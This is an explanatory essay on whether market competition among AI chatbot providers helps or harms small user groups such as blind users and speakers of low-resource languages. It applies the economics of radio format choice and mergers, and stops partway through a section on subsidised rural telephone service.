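# Does market competition among AI providers improve or erode protections for minority user groups?

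## What would it mean for AI competition to protect a small group?

AI providers, such as the makers of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, compete for users and money. Economists usually expect such competition to lower prices and raise quality for the ordinary customer. But disabled people, speakers of small languages, children and people in crisis each make up a small share of a large provider's users and have needs that most other users lack. A provider can meet those needs, ignore them or do harm, and it is not obvious whether it will behave better with many rivals or few.

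Suppose a blind woman uses a chatbot to describe photographs, menus and letters. If the descriptions are vague, she can switch to a rival the same day, and the first company loses her subscription. A company can therefore win her as a customer by improving its image descriptions. Now suppose a man messages a chatbot because he is thinking about suicide. He didn't choose it by comparing how chatbots respond to suicidal people, and he won't compare them during the crisis. He may even be annoyed if it gives him a helpline number. Improving the chatbot's crisis replies may save his life without winning the company any customers.

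### Small in number, in spending or in influence

A *minority user group* is a small part of a provider's customers who share a need that most customers lack. The group need not be an ethnic minority. The same group can be a minority for one provider and not for another. Blind people are a minority user group for OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, but not for a company that sells screen readers (programs that read a display aloud).

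A group can be small in number, in spending or in influence, and a group that is small in one way may be large in another. ChatGPT had 35 million paying consumers in July 2025 and nearly 800 million weekly users by August, according to Epoch AI's *The changing drivers of LLM adoption* (2025), so about 95% of its users brought in no subscription money. They now bring in some money through advertising. Similarweb's *AI Search Stats 2026* (2026) estimates that about 26% of ChatGPT's responses carry an advertisement, though speakers of a language that few advertisers write in presumably bring in less. Conversely, a few customers with expensive needs can matter a great deal. On OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers buy access to hundreds of AI models, the models of Anthropic (the maker of Claude) process about 12% of the tokens, the word fragments by which sellers bill, but take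 in roughly half of the money, as Fortune (2026) reported.

Te reo Māori, the language of New Zealand's indigenous people, is at the other extreme. It is a *low-resource language*, meaning there is little digital text or speech to train AI on. In Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), the company's technology chief, Raffi Krikorian, writes that the language "has no commercial market to speak of". A broadcaster in the far north of the country builds speech models for it anyway.

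A group's influence is how much a provider changes its plans because of what the group wants. It depends mostly on *marginal customers*, those close to buying, leaving or switching, because a small change in the product can win or lose them. A firm has little reason to improve the product for a customer who will stay regardless. Children may have little influence even if they are numerous, because a parent or school often picks the product. Five blind engineers at a large corporate client could have more influence than ten thousand blind users on free accounts if the client refuses to renew its contract until the software works with a screen reader.

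### Features and safeguards

A *protection* is anything that stops a provider from excluding a group, serving it badly or harming it. There are two kinds, and the blind woman and the man in crisis each need a different one.

She needs a feature that her group wants and would switch providers to get, such as good image descriptions, accurate captions for deaf users or fluent Welsh. He needs a *safeguard*, a limit or response that the maker builds into a product to prevent harm and that few customers ask for. Examples include crisis support and a refusal to play a romantic partner to a thirteen-year-old.

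Some customers would pay to avoid safeguards. Awan, Munaf and Noor (2026), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, surveyed 388 chatbot users in late 2025 and found that their two most persistent frustrations were content filtering and made-up answers. Users of Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's xAI, gave its content policy as a reason for choosing it. The respondents came mainly from technology forums, so they don't represent the public. A content filter is also different from crisis support, though customers can see both as a refusal.

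The line between the two kinds is not always sharp. It depends on whether somebody would notice a missing protection and change provider because of it. Parents sometimes demand protections for minors and will cancel an account over them, so those safeguards act much like features. The blind woman notices a vague description but may never catch a confident mistake, and she can't switch providers over a mistake she hasn't noticed.

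### What a protection costs, and who would leave

Most protections carry a *fixed cost*, one that stays the same however many people use the product. Suppose that adapting a model to a language costs $2 million a year in recordings, translators and testing. If each speaker brings in $10 a year beyond the cost of serving them, the provider breaks even at 200,000 speakers. It would lose $1.5 million a year on a language with 50,000 speakers, however much those speakers value the product.

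A *switching cost* is whatever a customer loses by changing provider, such as money, saved conversations or familiarity with the product. It looks low for chatbots, but habit still has some effect. Awan and colleagues found that people whose first AI tool was ChatGPT rated it 1.34 points higher, on a five-point scale, than people who had come to it from a competitor. Members of some groups probably lose more than others by switching. A screen-reader user has to learn a new layout by ear, and a lonely person may have spent a year confiding in one chatbot.

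Many people avoid the choice by using several providers at once, which is called *multi-homing*. In Pew Research Center's *ChatGPT tops the list of chatbots Americans use, across age groups* (2026), the shares of American adults who ever use each of seven chatbots add up to 116%. About half of the adults surveyed use chatbots at all, so the average user has tried a little over two. Among the enthusiasts Awan and colleagues questioned, 82% used two or more.

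Businesses are less likely to divide their usage among models. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, found that in a given month more than half of firms relied on one model, and that most firms using several sent over 90% of their usage to one. Using several providers, or multi-homing, helps a small group because the blind woman can keep one chatbot for pictures and another for everything else. But it also weakens her threat to leave, because a provider with poor image descriptions loses a few of her questions and keeps her subscription.

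Somebody has to cover the cost, and the money can come from three places.

- **The group's own spending.** Members pay through subscriptions, purchases or the advertising they attract. The Māori broadcaster's work is a version of this in kind, since the community supplied the recordings.
- **A cross-subsidy.** The provider charges some customers more than they cost in order to serve others below cost. This needs a profit to draw on, and a rival that takes only the profitable customers (*cream-skimming*) can remove it.
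- **A legal duty.** A legislature or regulator obliges every provider to supply the protection. Telephone regulators had a broad form of this in *universal service*, the policy that everyone should get a basic service at an affordable price, including people who are costly to serve.

If the law requires all competing AI providers to protect a small group, customers or shareholders still bear the cost, but no provider can gain by dropping the protection.

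### The AI market in late 2026

Three American companies lead in AI capability. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in October in *The Epoch Brief*, the research group Epoch AI's newsletter, that models from Anthropic and OpenAI shared the top of Epoch's capability index, with Google closer behind than at any time since February.

The most detailed recent count of chatbot use comes from the marketing firm Momentic, whose *Top AI Chatbots by Market Share November 2026* (2026) uses Similarweb's estimates of web traffic. ChatGPT had 56.6% of October's visits to the seven largest assistants, followed by Gemini with 24.7%, Claude with 11.7%, China's DeepSeek with 3.5%, Grok with 1.9%, Perplexity with 0.8% and Microsoft Copilot with 0.7%.

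*Concentration* is how far a few firms hold most of a market. Economists often measure it with the *Herfindahl index*, the sum of the squared percentage shares, which is 10,000 for a monopoly and 1,000 for ten equal firms. For the seven assistants it is

56.6² + 24.7² + 11.7² + 3.5² + 1.9² + 0.8² + 0.7² ≈ 3,970.

ChatGPT accounts for four fifths of that total. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same index, here about two and a half. In May 2025, when ChatGPT had 79% of visits, the index was about 6,350, equivalent to roughly one and a half equal-sized firms.

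Estimates of ChatGPT's market share vary widely with the measure used. Web visits leave out mobile apps. When the consultancy Graphite added app sessions, it estimated that ChatGPT held more than 81% of sessions and that no rival reached 10% (EconoTimes, *Graphite Estimates ChatGPT Holds More Than 81% of Sessions*, 2026). By another measure, reported in June, ChatGPT had already lost its majority (Hale, *ChatGPT market share falls below 50% for first time*, 2026).

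Estimates of business spending conflict too. Brookings' *What happens when AI companies compete with their customers?* (2026) uses figures from the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures, which put Anthropic first. A survey by another venture firm, a16z, put OpenAI first with about 56%. Menlo has invested in Anthropic and a16z in OpenAI, which is a reason to be cautious about both estimates.

| What the count covers | Leader's share | Herfindahl index |
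|---|---|---|
| Web visits, seven assistants, October 2026 (Momentic) | ChatGPT, 56.6% | about 3,970 |
| Web and app sessions, six assistants, September 2026 (EconoTimes) | ChatGPT, over 81% | above 6,600 |
| Business spending, end of 2025 (Brookings) | Anthropic, 40% | 2,770 to 2,910 |
| Business spending, survey (a16z) | OpenAI, about 56% | above 3,100 |

All four counts show a concentrated market, but they differ on whether one firm or three hold most of the business. Momentic's count omits Meta AI (which is built into Meta's own apps), the big Chinese assistants, and companion apps such as Character.AI. Companion apps matter for studying young users, since 7% of American adults under 30 have used Character.AI, according to Pew Research Center.

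Behind the leading models are many *open-weight* models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, alter and run. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) estimated that the best of them trailed the best closed models by 93 days on 3 December. Mozilla cites an average gap of about four months, and Mantell and Stewart put it at six to seven months for cybersecurity skills. Demirer and colleagues found open-weight models about 90% cheaper than closed models of similar ability, but in their 2025 data the open-weight models still had under 30% of OpenRouter's tokens. By July 2026, five Chinese open-weight models held the top five places on OpenRouter by weekly use, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026).

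Many companies rent a closed model or run an open one, and sell products built on it, such as tutoring services, coding tools or companion apps.

### Is the market heading for monopoly?

A *natural monopoly* is a market that one firm can serve more cheaply than two or more could. Natural monopolies tend to arise when fixed costs are high and each extra unit costs little. The law scholars Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman argue that AI fits this description because training a leading model is very expensive but answering one more question is cheap, just as a railway is expensive to build but can carry one more passenger cheaply. They also point to *network effects*, where a product improves as more people use it. More users supply more training data, which improves the model and draws more users. Very few firms make the most capable models today. Brookings notes that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's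 chief executive, has attributed the small number of firms to the cost of development. Even Apple chose to use Google's models rather than build its own.

Goldstein and Salib (2026) reply to both arguments in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*. They grant that being first is expensive, but argue that matching the leader six months later is cheap, because algorithms keep getting more efficient and each further gain in ability takes disproportionately more computing. Followers can therefore turn every advance into a commodity. On network effects, they argue that user conversations are worth less than they were, because progress now comes mainly from reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems in virtual environments that engineers build. Even if some market power did build up, they would leave the industry alone for now, because firms fund innovation in the hope of profit.

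The evidence from the past two years mostly supports them. Demirer and colleagues found that Anthropic, Google and xAI each led OpenRouter at some point in 2025, and that a top model usually kept its place for only a few months. ChatGPT's share of web visits fell from about 76% to 53% in the year to May 2026.

But Similarweb traces most of that loss to Gemini, which Google can put in front of people through its search engine, Android and its office software. Owning products that people already use is a path to dominance that has little to do with training costs, and Goldstein and Salib don't address it in their two main arguments. The fast followers they describe also depend on companies continuing to give models away and on governments allowing it. According to Mozilla, Washington debated banning open weights this year and decided against it. The market is closer to a few firms that keep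 changing places than to an emerging monopoly, but not by enough to justify confidence about 2030.

The argument is also about general-purpose models, but the definition of natural monopoly applies just as well to a single adaptation. One firm can build a speech model for a language with 50,000 speakers more cheaply than two firms can each build their own, however many companies compete to offer English email tools.

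### Who decides on each protection

Competition can be strong in one layer of the AI industry and weak in another, so it matters which layer a protection comes from. The three layers that affect users most directly are the model, the application and the device.

The company that trains a model largely determines, through its choice of training data and tests, how well the model describes pictures or understands Welsh. If the model is open-weight, others can improve it, and a community can adapt it to a language the company ignored. The app's developer decides whether its buttons have labels that a screen reader can read aloud. The maker of the phone or computer decides how well the built-in screen reader works and how much of other companies' apps it can access.

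The same three parties can add safeguards. A model's creator can train it to respond with care to someone who mentions suicide. An application's developer can add a helpline panel, an age check or a limit on late-night sessions, and a device maker can offer parental controls. The creator of an open-weight model can't enforce its safeguard after the model is downloaded, because a developer can retrain the model to remove it.

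The creator of a closed model can cut off a customer's access to it. Anthropic's terms forbid customers to use its models to build competing products, and Brookings reports that Anthropic has cut off the coding start-up Windsurf, as OpenAI was about to buy it, as well as OpenAI itself and xAI. All three cases were disputes between rivals. A creator could use the same power to require safeguards in every application built on its model, or to shut out a small firm whose app for blind people had begun to compete with its own.

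The number of competitors varies greatly by layer. Three companies make the leading closed models, dozens publish open ones, and nobody has a good count of the applications. Most phones run on software from Apple or Google. The blind woman can switch chatbots in an afternoon, but she will usually use the new one through Apple's or Google's screen reader.

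## Does a small group fare better with one owner or several rivals?

Suppose a feature for a minority user group costs $2 million a year to build and maintain. The group has 500,000 members, and each brings in $20 a year beyond the cost of serving them, so a provider needs 100,000 members to break even. A single firm serving all of them takes in $10 million and makes $8 million after paying for the feature. If ten firms have 50,000 members each and the members never switch, any firm that builds the feature takes in only $1 million and loses $1 million after paying for it, so no firm builds it.

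If the members do switch, the first firm to build the feature draws them away from the other nine and makes up to $8 million. Rivals will then copy it. Up to five firms can break even, with 100,000 members each. A sixth would leave each firm with about 83,000 members and a loss. With five firms, the industry spends $10 million a year on something one firm could supply for $2 million. The members may think this is worth the money, since they get five versions to choose from.

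The $8 million assumes that members would buy nothing if nobody offered the feature. Suppose instead that 450,000 of them would complain but keep buying the ordinary product. A single provider already has their money, so the feature would bring in only the remaining 50,000 people and $1 million, half of what it costs. The economist Michael Spence made a similar point about quality, that a monopolist responds to the customers who are about to leave. With ten rivals, each starts with 45,000 of the members who would keep buying. The first to build the feature can win the other 405,000 as well as the 50,000 who would otherwise buy nothing, worth up to $9.1 million a year.

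So a single provider serves people well if they would otherwise go without the product, and badly if they would put up with what they have. Competing providers serve people well if they are the kind of users who switch between providers.

### Preference externalities

Each member of the group makes it slightly more likely that someone will build the feature for the others. The economist Joel Waldfogel named such effects in *Preference Externalities* (1999). A *preference externality* is the benefit or harm a consumer gets from how many other people share, or do not share, their tastes. For example, someone in Fargo, North Dakota, who wants Afghan food will find a restaurant only if enough other people there want it too.

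When people with different tastes join a market, they can leave some existing customers worse off, as Waldfogel shows with an example about fruit shops. Suppose a shop needs ten customers to stay open. Five people in a town eat only apples, and five prefer bananas but will eat apples, so an apple shop can survive on all ten. Then five people who eat only bananas move in. A banana shop can now attract ten customers, which leaves the apple shop with five. It closes, and the apple eaters have nothing. If a shop could survive on one customer, both would open and nobody would lose, so the harm comes from the fixed cost.

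A captioning app for deaf people might earn half its income from hearing users who watch videos on noisy trains. If the big assistants add captions that are good enough for a train, the hearing users leave, and the app may close even though no deaf user wanted to switch.

Radio is a good place to look for these effects because a station costs the same to run however many people listen, its signal reaches only a limited area, and American cities differ a lot in who lives there. Waldfogel used 1997 data on 246 local markets and nearly 6,000 stations. He called a programming format black-targeted if more than half of its listeners nationally were black. Those formats drew 61% of black listening and about 3% of white listening. On average, 1.9 of a market's 24.5 commercial stations were black-targeted.

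He found that markets had 6.9 more black-targeted stations for each extra million black residents and 0.6 fewer for each extra million white residents. The share of black residents listening to the radio in an average quarter-hour was about three percentage points higher for each extra million black residents and didn't vary with the number of white residents. The results for Hispanic listeners were similar but less precise, since he had listening data for only 51 markets.

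A shortage of radio frequencies could produce the same numbers, because a station for one group would then take a frequency from another. Waldfogel repeated the station counts using only the 60 markets with fewer than 750,000 people and got much the same result. Comparing cities at a single point in time can't rule out every other difference between them, but the basic finding is hard to explain away. Living among many other listeners didn't help black listeners unless those others wanted the same stations. Similarly, a small group of chatbot users may not benefit from a provider's hundreds of millions of other customers unless the provider chooses to spend some of those customers' money on the group.

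### What a welfare weight measures

Even a planner who cared equally about everybody would give a smaller group fewer stations, because each station would reach fewer people. Berry, Eizenberg and Waldfogel (2014), in *Fixed Costs and the Product Market Treatment of Preference Minorities*, therefore looked for a better test of bias than counting stations.

Their worked example has a majority of 1,000 people and a minority of 500. Everyone buys only products aimed at their own group. The first product for a group attracts a quarter of its members, the second another eighth, the third another sixteenth, and so on. Every product costs 100 to supply, each customer pays 1, and products for the same group divide its customers equally. Firms keep entering as long as they can cover their costs. The majority gets four products with about 117 customers each, because a fifth would cut that to about 97.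 The minority gets one product with 125 customers, because two would have about 94 each.

The fourth majority product brought in only 31 people who weren't already buying and took the rest of its customers from the other three. Spending the same 100 on a second product for the minority would have brought in about 62 new people. A planner could approve of the fourth majority product only by valuing a new majority customer at least twice as highly as a new minority customer.

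That relative value is a *welfare weight*. Although no planner chose the stations on American radio, one can calculate how much a planner would have to care about each group's listeners for the actual line-up to be the best use of the money. This requires knowing how many extra listeners one more station of each type would attract and how much it would cost to run. Berry and colleagues estimated the listening from 2005 audience data. They inferred the costs by reasoning that existing stations must at least break even while one more would lose money, which gave roughly $2.1 million a year for a station aimed at white listeners and $1.5 million for one aimed at black listeners. Where the method allowed a range of figures, they chose those least likely to produce a finding of bias.

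The line-ups implied weights two to three times higher for white than for black listeners across 127 markets, and one and a half to two times higher for non-Hispanic than for Hispanic listeners across 83 markets. The estimates assume only fixed costs and different tastes, with no prejudice among station owners.

These headline figures also depend on the assumption that advertisers pay less to reach minority listeners. An earlier study found that revenue per listener was about 25% lower at minority-targeted stations. When Berry and colleagues assumed equal prices, the white weight fell to between 1.5 and 1.9 times the black weight, and the lower estimates were no longer statistically distinguishable from equal treatment. The Hispanic gap almost disappeared. So part of the bias comes from advertisers, which is a bad sign for any group that uses an advertising-funded chatbot and that few companies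 want to reach.

The weights also depend a good deal on which groups listen to which stations. About a tenth of white listening went to black-targeted stations, which helped sustain them, so the planner could justify those stations with less weight on black listeners. Hardly any non-Hispanic people listened to Spanish-language stations. Hispanic listeners did about half of their listening on other stations, compared with a quarter for black listeners, so they got more out of the majority's stations. When Berry and colleagues put both Hispanic patterns into the black-white calculation, the weight on a black listener rose from half that of a white listener to about 30% more. The factor of two or three describes black and white radio audiences in 2005, and it would be a mistake to apply it to other groups or products.

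### Caplan's opera recording

In a 2008 Econlib reply to Waldfogel's book *The Tyranny of the Market*, the economist Bryan Caplan argued that the worry was overblown. He described himself as a minority of one whom the market regularly delights. A company reissued a Hong Kong film he wanted about a year after it went off the market. A cartoon took about five years to reach DVD. EMI had just re-released a recording of Wagner's *Ring* operas that he had wanted since he was a student, for less than half its 1989 price after inflation.

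All of these pass the break-even test easily. EMI had paid the orchestra decades before, so its remaining fixed cost was little more than pressing the discs, and Amazon could reach buyers everywhere. If the reissue cost $30,000 and each set brought in $15, 2,000 buyers would have been enough. One of Caplan's readers objected that Caplan was not a group of one but the overlap of several much larger groups. That seems right, since plenty of people like Wagner and plenty like Hong Kong films, and each company needed buyers for only one of these tastes at a time.

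Waldfogel wouldn't have disputed any of this. At the end of his 1999 paper, he predicted that satellite and internet radio would help people whose tastes differ from their neighbours', because a station could then draw its audience from the whole country. The two economists agree about the mechanism but disagree about how many products can, like a reissued opera, find enough customers by selling across a wide area.

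Some AI products resemble Caplan's examples. An open-weight model is like EMI's master tape, because someone else has already paid for the expensive part and a small community need only pay to adapt it. But the internet can't gather more buyers for a product in a language that has only 50,000 speakers worldwide. Caplan's examples also leave out the harm done by waiting. By his own account, he could afford Wagner's *Ring* about eleven years before he could buy it. A seven-year-old who needs software that understands her speech would be about 18 after a wait that long.

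Another reader made a better argument for Caplan's side. If voters decide what gets made, the median voter will choose something for herself, whereas a market at least gives somebody a reason to serve small groups. That is a fair reason not to assume that governments will look after these groups when firms don't, but it has no bearing on whether one firm or several would serve them better.

### Why rivals duplicate the popular format

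In the example with 1,000 and 500 people, a single owner of all the products would run two for the majority and one for the minority. The owner would not build the third or fourth product for the majority, because the third adds about 62 customers and costs 100. The minority gets one product under either arrangement, so only the majority loses from single ownership. In this kind of arithmetic, concentration can help a minority only if something limits the total number of products, so that a duplicate for the majority takes a place the minority could have had. Radio frequencies were limited in this way when the economist Peter Steiner wrote about radio competition in 1952.

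*Market Provision of Broadcasting* (Anderson and Coate, 1999) illustrates Steiner's argument with a town where three quarters of the audience like country music and one quarter like talk. One station already plays country. If a second owner also plays country, he gets half of the country audience, which is 37.5% of the town. If he broadcasts talk, he gets 25%. So he plays country, and the talk fans have no station.

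To see when this changes, let m be the minority's share of the audience and k the number of stations already on the majority format. Another majority station would get an equal slice of the majority, or (1 − m)/(k + 1). A minority station would get m. A new owner picks the minority format only when

(1 − m)/(k + 1) < m.

If 25% of the audience prefers talk and the rest prefer country, a second country station gets 37.5% of the audience and a third gets 25%, the same as it would get by offering talk. A fourth would get only 18.75%, so its owner would prefer talk. If the minority is 1% of the audience, there must be 99 majority stations before a new owner would rather serve the minority, because the hundredth majority station would get only 0.99%. Each of those 99 stations would have to survive on about 1% of the audience. If they can't, new stations will stop entering the market before any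 of them serves the minority.

An owner of both stations gains no listeners by playing country on both, because one country station already reaches 75% of the town. A country station and a talk station together reach everyone. The owner will broadcast talk as long as revenue from the other quarter of the audience covers the cost of the second station. In that case, the monopolist serves the minority that two rivals ignored.

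*Television Duopoly in Small Markets and Diversity of the Airwaves*, by the law professor Matthew Spitzer, works through a version with partial mergers. His town has 1,000 viewers, of whom 700 want moderate news, 150 liberal and 150 conservative. Each watches ten hours a month, nine on a favoured station and one sampling the others, or none if no station suits them. With three separate owners, all three stations are moderate and get about 2,333 viewer-hours each. If one turned conservative, it would get 1,350 hours from conservatives and 700 from curious moderates, a total of 2,050, so its owner keeps it moderate.

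If one company owns two of the three stations, it has about 4,667 hours when both are moderate. If it turns one of them conservative, it gets 3,225 from the moderate station and 2,050 from the conservative one, or 5,275 in total. It gains because half of the viewing time that moderates take away from the converted station goes to the company's other station, whereas a separate owner would lose all of it to rivals. Spitzer concluded that regulators should presume in favour of television mergers in small towns. His article grew out of consulting work for the National Association of Broadcasters, the industry's trade body, though he says that it didn't pay for the article. The arithmetic is correct given its assumptions, but the result depends mostly on the assumption that viewers switch off when they can't get what they like.

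### When the minority will settle for second best

Beebe's *Institutional Structure and Program Choices in Television Markets* (1977) gives counterexamples to Steiner's result by changing that assumption. If talk fans will listen to country when there is no talk, one country station reaches the whole town. An owner of two stations then gains nothing by putting talk on the second, since it would only draw listeners from his first, so he may as well close it.

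Rivals behave differently because a new talk station takes its listeners from other owners. With k country stations already on the air, another country station would get 1/(k + 1) of the town, while a talk station would get m. A new rival therefore chooses talk once 1/(k + 1) falls below m, so competition still serves the minority, though a little later than before.

| Minority's share of the audience | Majority stations needed before a new rival serves a minority that refuses the majority format | The same, if the minority accepts it | Does one owner of two stations serve the minority? |
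|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 3 | 4 | Yes if it refuses, no if it accepts |
| 10% | 9 | 10 | Yes if it refuses, no if it accepts |
| 1% | 99 | 100 | Yes if it refuses, no if it accepts |

The last column applies only if the minority is large enough to pay for a station. A 1% minority usually isn't, and then neither arrangement helps it.

Anderson and Gabszewicz (2005), in *The media and advertising*, write that early work on broadcasting stressed two failures, duplication and catering to the lowest common denominator. Rivalry causes the duplication. A single owner has the stronger reason to aim at the lowest common denominator if its audience will accept second-choice programs. Spitzer found that the outcome in his own model also depends on what viewers will accept. If they are willing to watch a lot of second-choice news, the merged company shuts down one station's news and keeps the other's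 moderate.

In practice, most listeners will settle for a station aimed at another group if there is none for their own. In markets with no black-targeted station, Waldfogel found that 17.3% of black residents were listening to the radio in an average quarter-hour, all of them to stations aimed at white audiences. In markets with four or more black-targeted stations, the figure was 18.3%, and only a third of those listeners chose white-targeted stations. Most listeners chose black-targeted stations where several existed, but total listening was only slightly higher. A monopolist interested only in the size of his audience would therefore have had little reason to provide the stations these listeners evidently preferred. Steiner's assumption was wrong about most listeners but had some basis, since black and Hispanic audiences contained more people than white audiences who would listen only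 to stations aimed at their own group.

Minority user groups differ in the same way. Almost all adult Welsh speakers also speak English, and many will use a chatbot in English if its Welsh is poor. A single provider would keep these users anyway, so it has little reason to improve its Welsh, whereas a rival could win them by offering better Welsh. Blind users who can't find the button that starts a conversation can't use the app at all. A single provider gains all their subscriptions by labelling the button. If the rivals' apps all have the same fault, the first to fix it gains the same subscriptions, but may lose some of them when the others follow.

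### What happened when radio owners merged

Theory can favour either side, so economists have studied what owners do when they merge. *Do Mergers Increase Product Variety?* (Berry and Waldfogel, 2001) begins with three worked examples that give different results. The examples place radio programming on a line from 0 to 1, with listeners spread evenly along it. The farther the nearest station is from a person's taste, the less of the day that person listens.

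- **More variety.** Listeners are tolerant and a station costs 0.3, measured in the same units as the audience. Two rivals both settle in the middle, at 1/2, and earn 0.075 each. After a merger, their owner moves them to 1/4 and 3/4, where they stop competing with each other, and profit per station rises by more than 80%.
- **Less variety.** Listeners are four times as fussy and a station costs 0.2. Three rivals sit at 1/5, 1/2 and 4/5. A single owner closes the middle one and moves the others to 1/4 and 3/4. A newcomer at 1/2 couldn't cover its costs, so the gap stays.
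- **Crowding.** Listeners are just as fussy, but a station costs only 0.17, and a newcomer at 1/2 would make money. The owner moves his two stations inward, to 0.29 and 0.71, until the gap is too narrow for anyone to enter.

The people at the ends of the line are the closest thing here to a minority group, and they do best in the first case. In the third, if listeners are fussy and tune in only when a station is within a quarter of the line's length, everyone within 0.04 of either end drops out. The owner gives up these listeners to keep a rival away from the middle.

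Ordinary data can't easily show which of these cases is typical, because concentration is partly a result of the things we want to explain. A city with varied tastes, for example, may attract both more owners and more formats. Economists therefore look for an *instrument*, something that changes concentration without affecting variety in any other way. Berry and Waldfogel found one in the Telecommunications Act of 1996. Before the Act, a company could own three or four radio stations in a market. Afterwards it could own up to five in the smallest markets, six in those with 15 to 29 stations, seven in those with 30 to 44, and eight in the largest. The law therefore permitted more consolidation in some places than others, for reasons unrelated to local taste.

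Across 243 markets, the average Herfindahl index rose from 1,272 in 1993 to 2,096 in 1997. That is a fall from the equivalent of about eight equal-sized firms to about five. Berry and Waldfogel recorded these average changes in each group of markets:

| Stations received in 1993 | Markets | Change in owners | Change in stations | Change in formats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 15 | 55 | −0.33 | +3.94 | +2.73 |
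| 15 to 29 | 149 | −3.56 | +3.44 | +3.39 |
| 30 or more | 39 | −8.95 | +1.15 | +4.18 |

Markets that lost more owners gained fewer stations but more formats. With the ownership limits as the instrument, each lost owner led to an estimated 0.3 fewer stations and 0.15 more formats. The average market lost 3.7 owners, which would account for roughly half a format, or about a sixth of the growth in formats over the period.

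The evidence that consolidation increased the number of formats is weaker than the evidence that it reduced station openings. The ownership limits depend on market size, and large markets may have been diversifying anyway. Berry and Waldfogel could subtract the 1989 to 1993 trend for 158 markets. When they did, the effect on formats disappeared in the estimates that used the instrument, and the simpler estimate showed formats falling as the number of owners fell. The fall in station openings held up in every check. They can say with some confidence that consolidation reduced the number of stations without reducing the number of formats.

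They also found signs of crowding. Formats were similar but not identical in 17.6% of randomly chosen pairs of stations, 22.0% of pairs with the same owner in different cities, and 27.7% of pairs with the same owner in the same city. Trade journalists called one company's cluster of New York stations for female listeners the "Wall of Women". Owners placed their stations closer together in format in larger markets, where newcomers can survive in smaller gaps.

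A more basic problem with this evidence is that the number of formats can rise without helping a minority group. A hybrid of adult contemporary and top 40 counts as a new format but does nothing for Spanish speakers, and hybrids of that sort grew from 0.18% of stations to 2.01% in four years. The count also depends on the categories used. The Federal Communications Commission used different ones and found that the number of formats grew by less in large markets in the years after the Act.

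Sweeting (2010), in *The Effects of Mergers on Product Positioning*, compared music stations by the artists they played instead of relying on format categories. He had playlists from 1,094 stations between 1998 and 2001, and he concentrated on pairs with the same format in the same city. Two stations with the same owner devoted on average 66% of their playlists to artists that the other didn't play at all, against 55% for stations with different owners. Pairs came under common ownership or left it 46 times during the period, mostly through mergers, and he tracked what happened to their playlists.

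After merging, owners made their own stations less alike, as Steiner would have expected. But they moved them closer to competitors' stations instead of playing music that nobody else was playing, and total variety didn't rise. The merged stations took listeners from other stations with the same format, and the format's overall audience stayed the same. If mergers had led owners to serve neglected listeners, some people who hadn't been listening should have started.

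Sweeting had no instrumental variable and relied on the timing of the changes. He mainly compared stations within the same format, though he also checked whether stations changed format after a merger and found little evidence that they did. He studied pairs of stations, not the number of formats in a city, so his results don't directly contradict Berry and Waldfogel's, but they make the optimistic reading of the 1996 mergers harder to believe. An owner with two similar products has a reason to change one of them, but will usually move it to where the most customers are, which is more often a rival's market than a neglected minority's.

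No regulator was checking any of this. According to Sweeting, the Department of Justice challenged radio mergers only on the ground that they might raise advertising prices.

### How far radio carries over to AI

Radio listening is free, so a station earns the same from someone who loves its programmes as from someone who barely tolerates them. Anderson and Coate point out that the talk fans in their example may not get a station even if they value it at more than it costs to run, because advertising doesn't cover that cost. Subscriptions can solve this for AI. Ten thousand blind users who would each pay $300 a year for excellent image descriptions would bring in $3 million a year, which covers a good deal of development. But most chatbot users don't subscribe, and for them the radio example is close to accurate or even too optimistic, because a provider pays for the computing behind every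 answer, while an extra listener costs a station nothing.

The shortage of frequencies also has no exact counterpart among AI providers. Steiner's case for monopoly relies on a limited number of stations, so that a second country station displaces a talk station. Nobody needs a licence to launch an app for Welsh speakers, and a tenth general-purpose assistant doesn't stop anyone from launching one. But the underlying models are still scarce, and an app built on a model that works badly in Welsh will work badly too.

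A station can also broadcast only one thing at a time, whereas an AI assistant can describe a photograph for one person while it corrects another's Welsh. Some recent economic models of AI competition have providers tailoring their answers to each user. Every large AI provider is therefore less like Steiner's single station and more like his owner of many. It can add Welsh without abandoning English, and it will judge whether the extra cost is covered by how many people the feature wins or keeps. So the choice between one AI provider and several is a choice between one owner of many stations and several such owners. The early broadcasting models mostly left out this comparison, and Sweeting's data come closest to it.

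Some of the radio evidence should apply fairly well to AI providers. Both industries have fixed costs, and gaining users outside a small group doesn't by itself pay for a feature for that group. Radio listeners can also switch easily, much like people who use several chatbots. But if stations offered black listeners little even though switching was so easy, easy switching alone won't be enough for a group too small to cover a fixed cost.

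The radio mergers of the 1990s are a weaker guide to AI markets. They took the average market from the equivalent of eight equal-sized owners to five, while web visits to the leading AI assistants are already as concentrated as they would be with two and a half equal-sized providers. The radio data don't cover a fall from three owners to one. Almost all the evidence also concerns programmes that people noticed and chose. Listeners can tell when they dislike a station, but nobody in these studies measured whether a station harmed its audience.

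## What happened to subsidised telephone service when rivals entered?

Nobody required radio owners to serve unprofitable listeners, but American telephone regulators did protect one minority user group, rural households. Each customer needed a pair of copper wires running to a central switch, so a distant farmhouse cost far more to connect than a flat in Chicago. From the 1950s, regulators kept rural bills low by having other customers pay more than their service cost. This worked as long as those customers could not switch to another telephone company.

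### How the monopoly paid for rural lines

For decades AT&T carried the country's long-distance calls and owned the local companies that served most Americans. Small independent companies served many rural areas and country towns, and every local company had a monopoly in its territory. *The Universal Service Program* (Brock and Corbett, 2012), a case study for the Pew Charitable Trusts, traces the subsidy to decisions that moved part of the network's cost from local subscribers to people who made calls between states. Technology then made long-distance calls cheaper to carry, but regulators kept the price roughly constant and passed the growing profit to the local companies, using formulas that favoured small rural ones. Regulators also commonly set business rates above residential rates, and city rates above cost.

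Suppose a telephone company has 90 city lines that cost it $20 a month each and 10 rural lines that cost $60 each. Its monthly costs total $2,400, so it breaks even by charging every customer $24. Each city customer pays $4 more than their line costs, and the resulting $360 covers the $36 shortfall on each rural line.

Now a rival offers city customers a line for $21. If half of them leave, the old company has 45 city lines and 10 rural ones, costs of $1,500 and a break-even price of $27.27. The higher price drives away more city customers. Once they have all gone, the rural customers must pay $60 or give up their telephones.

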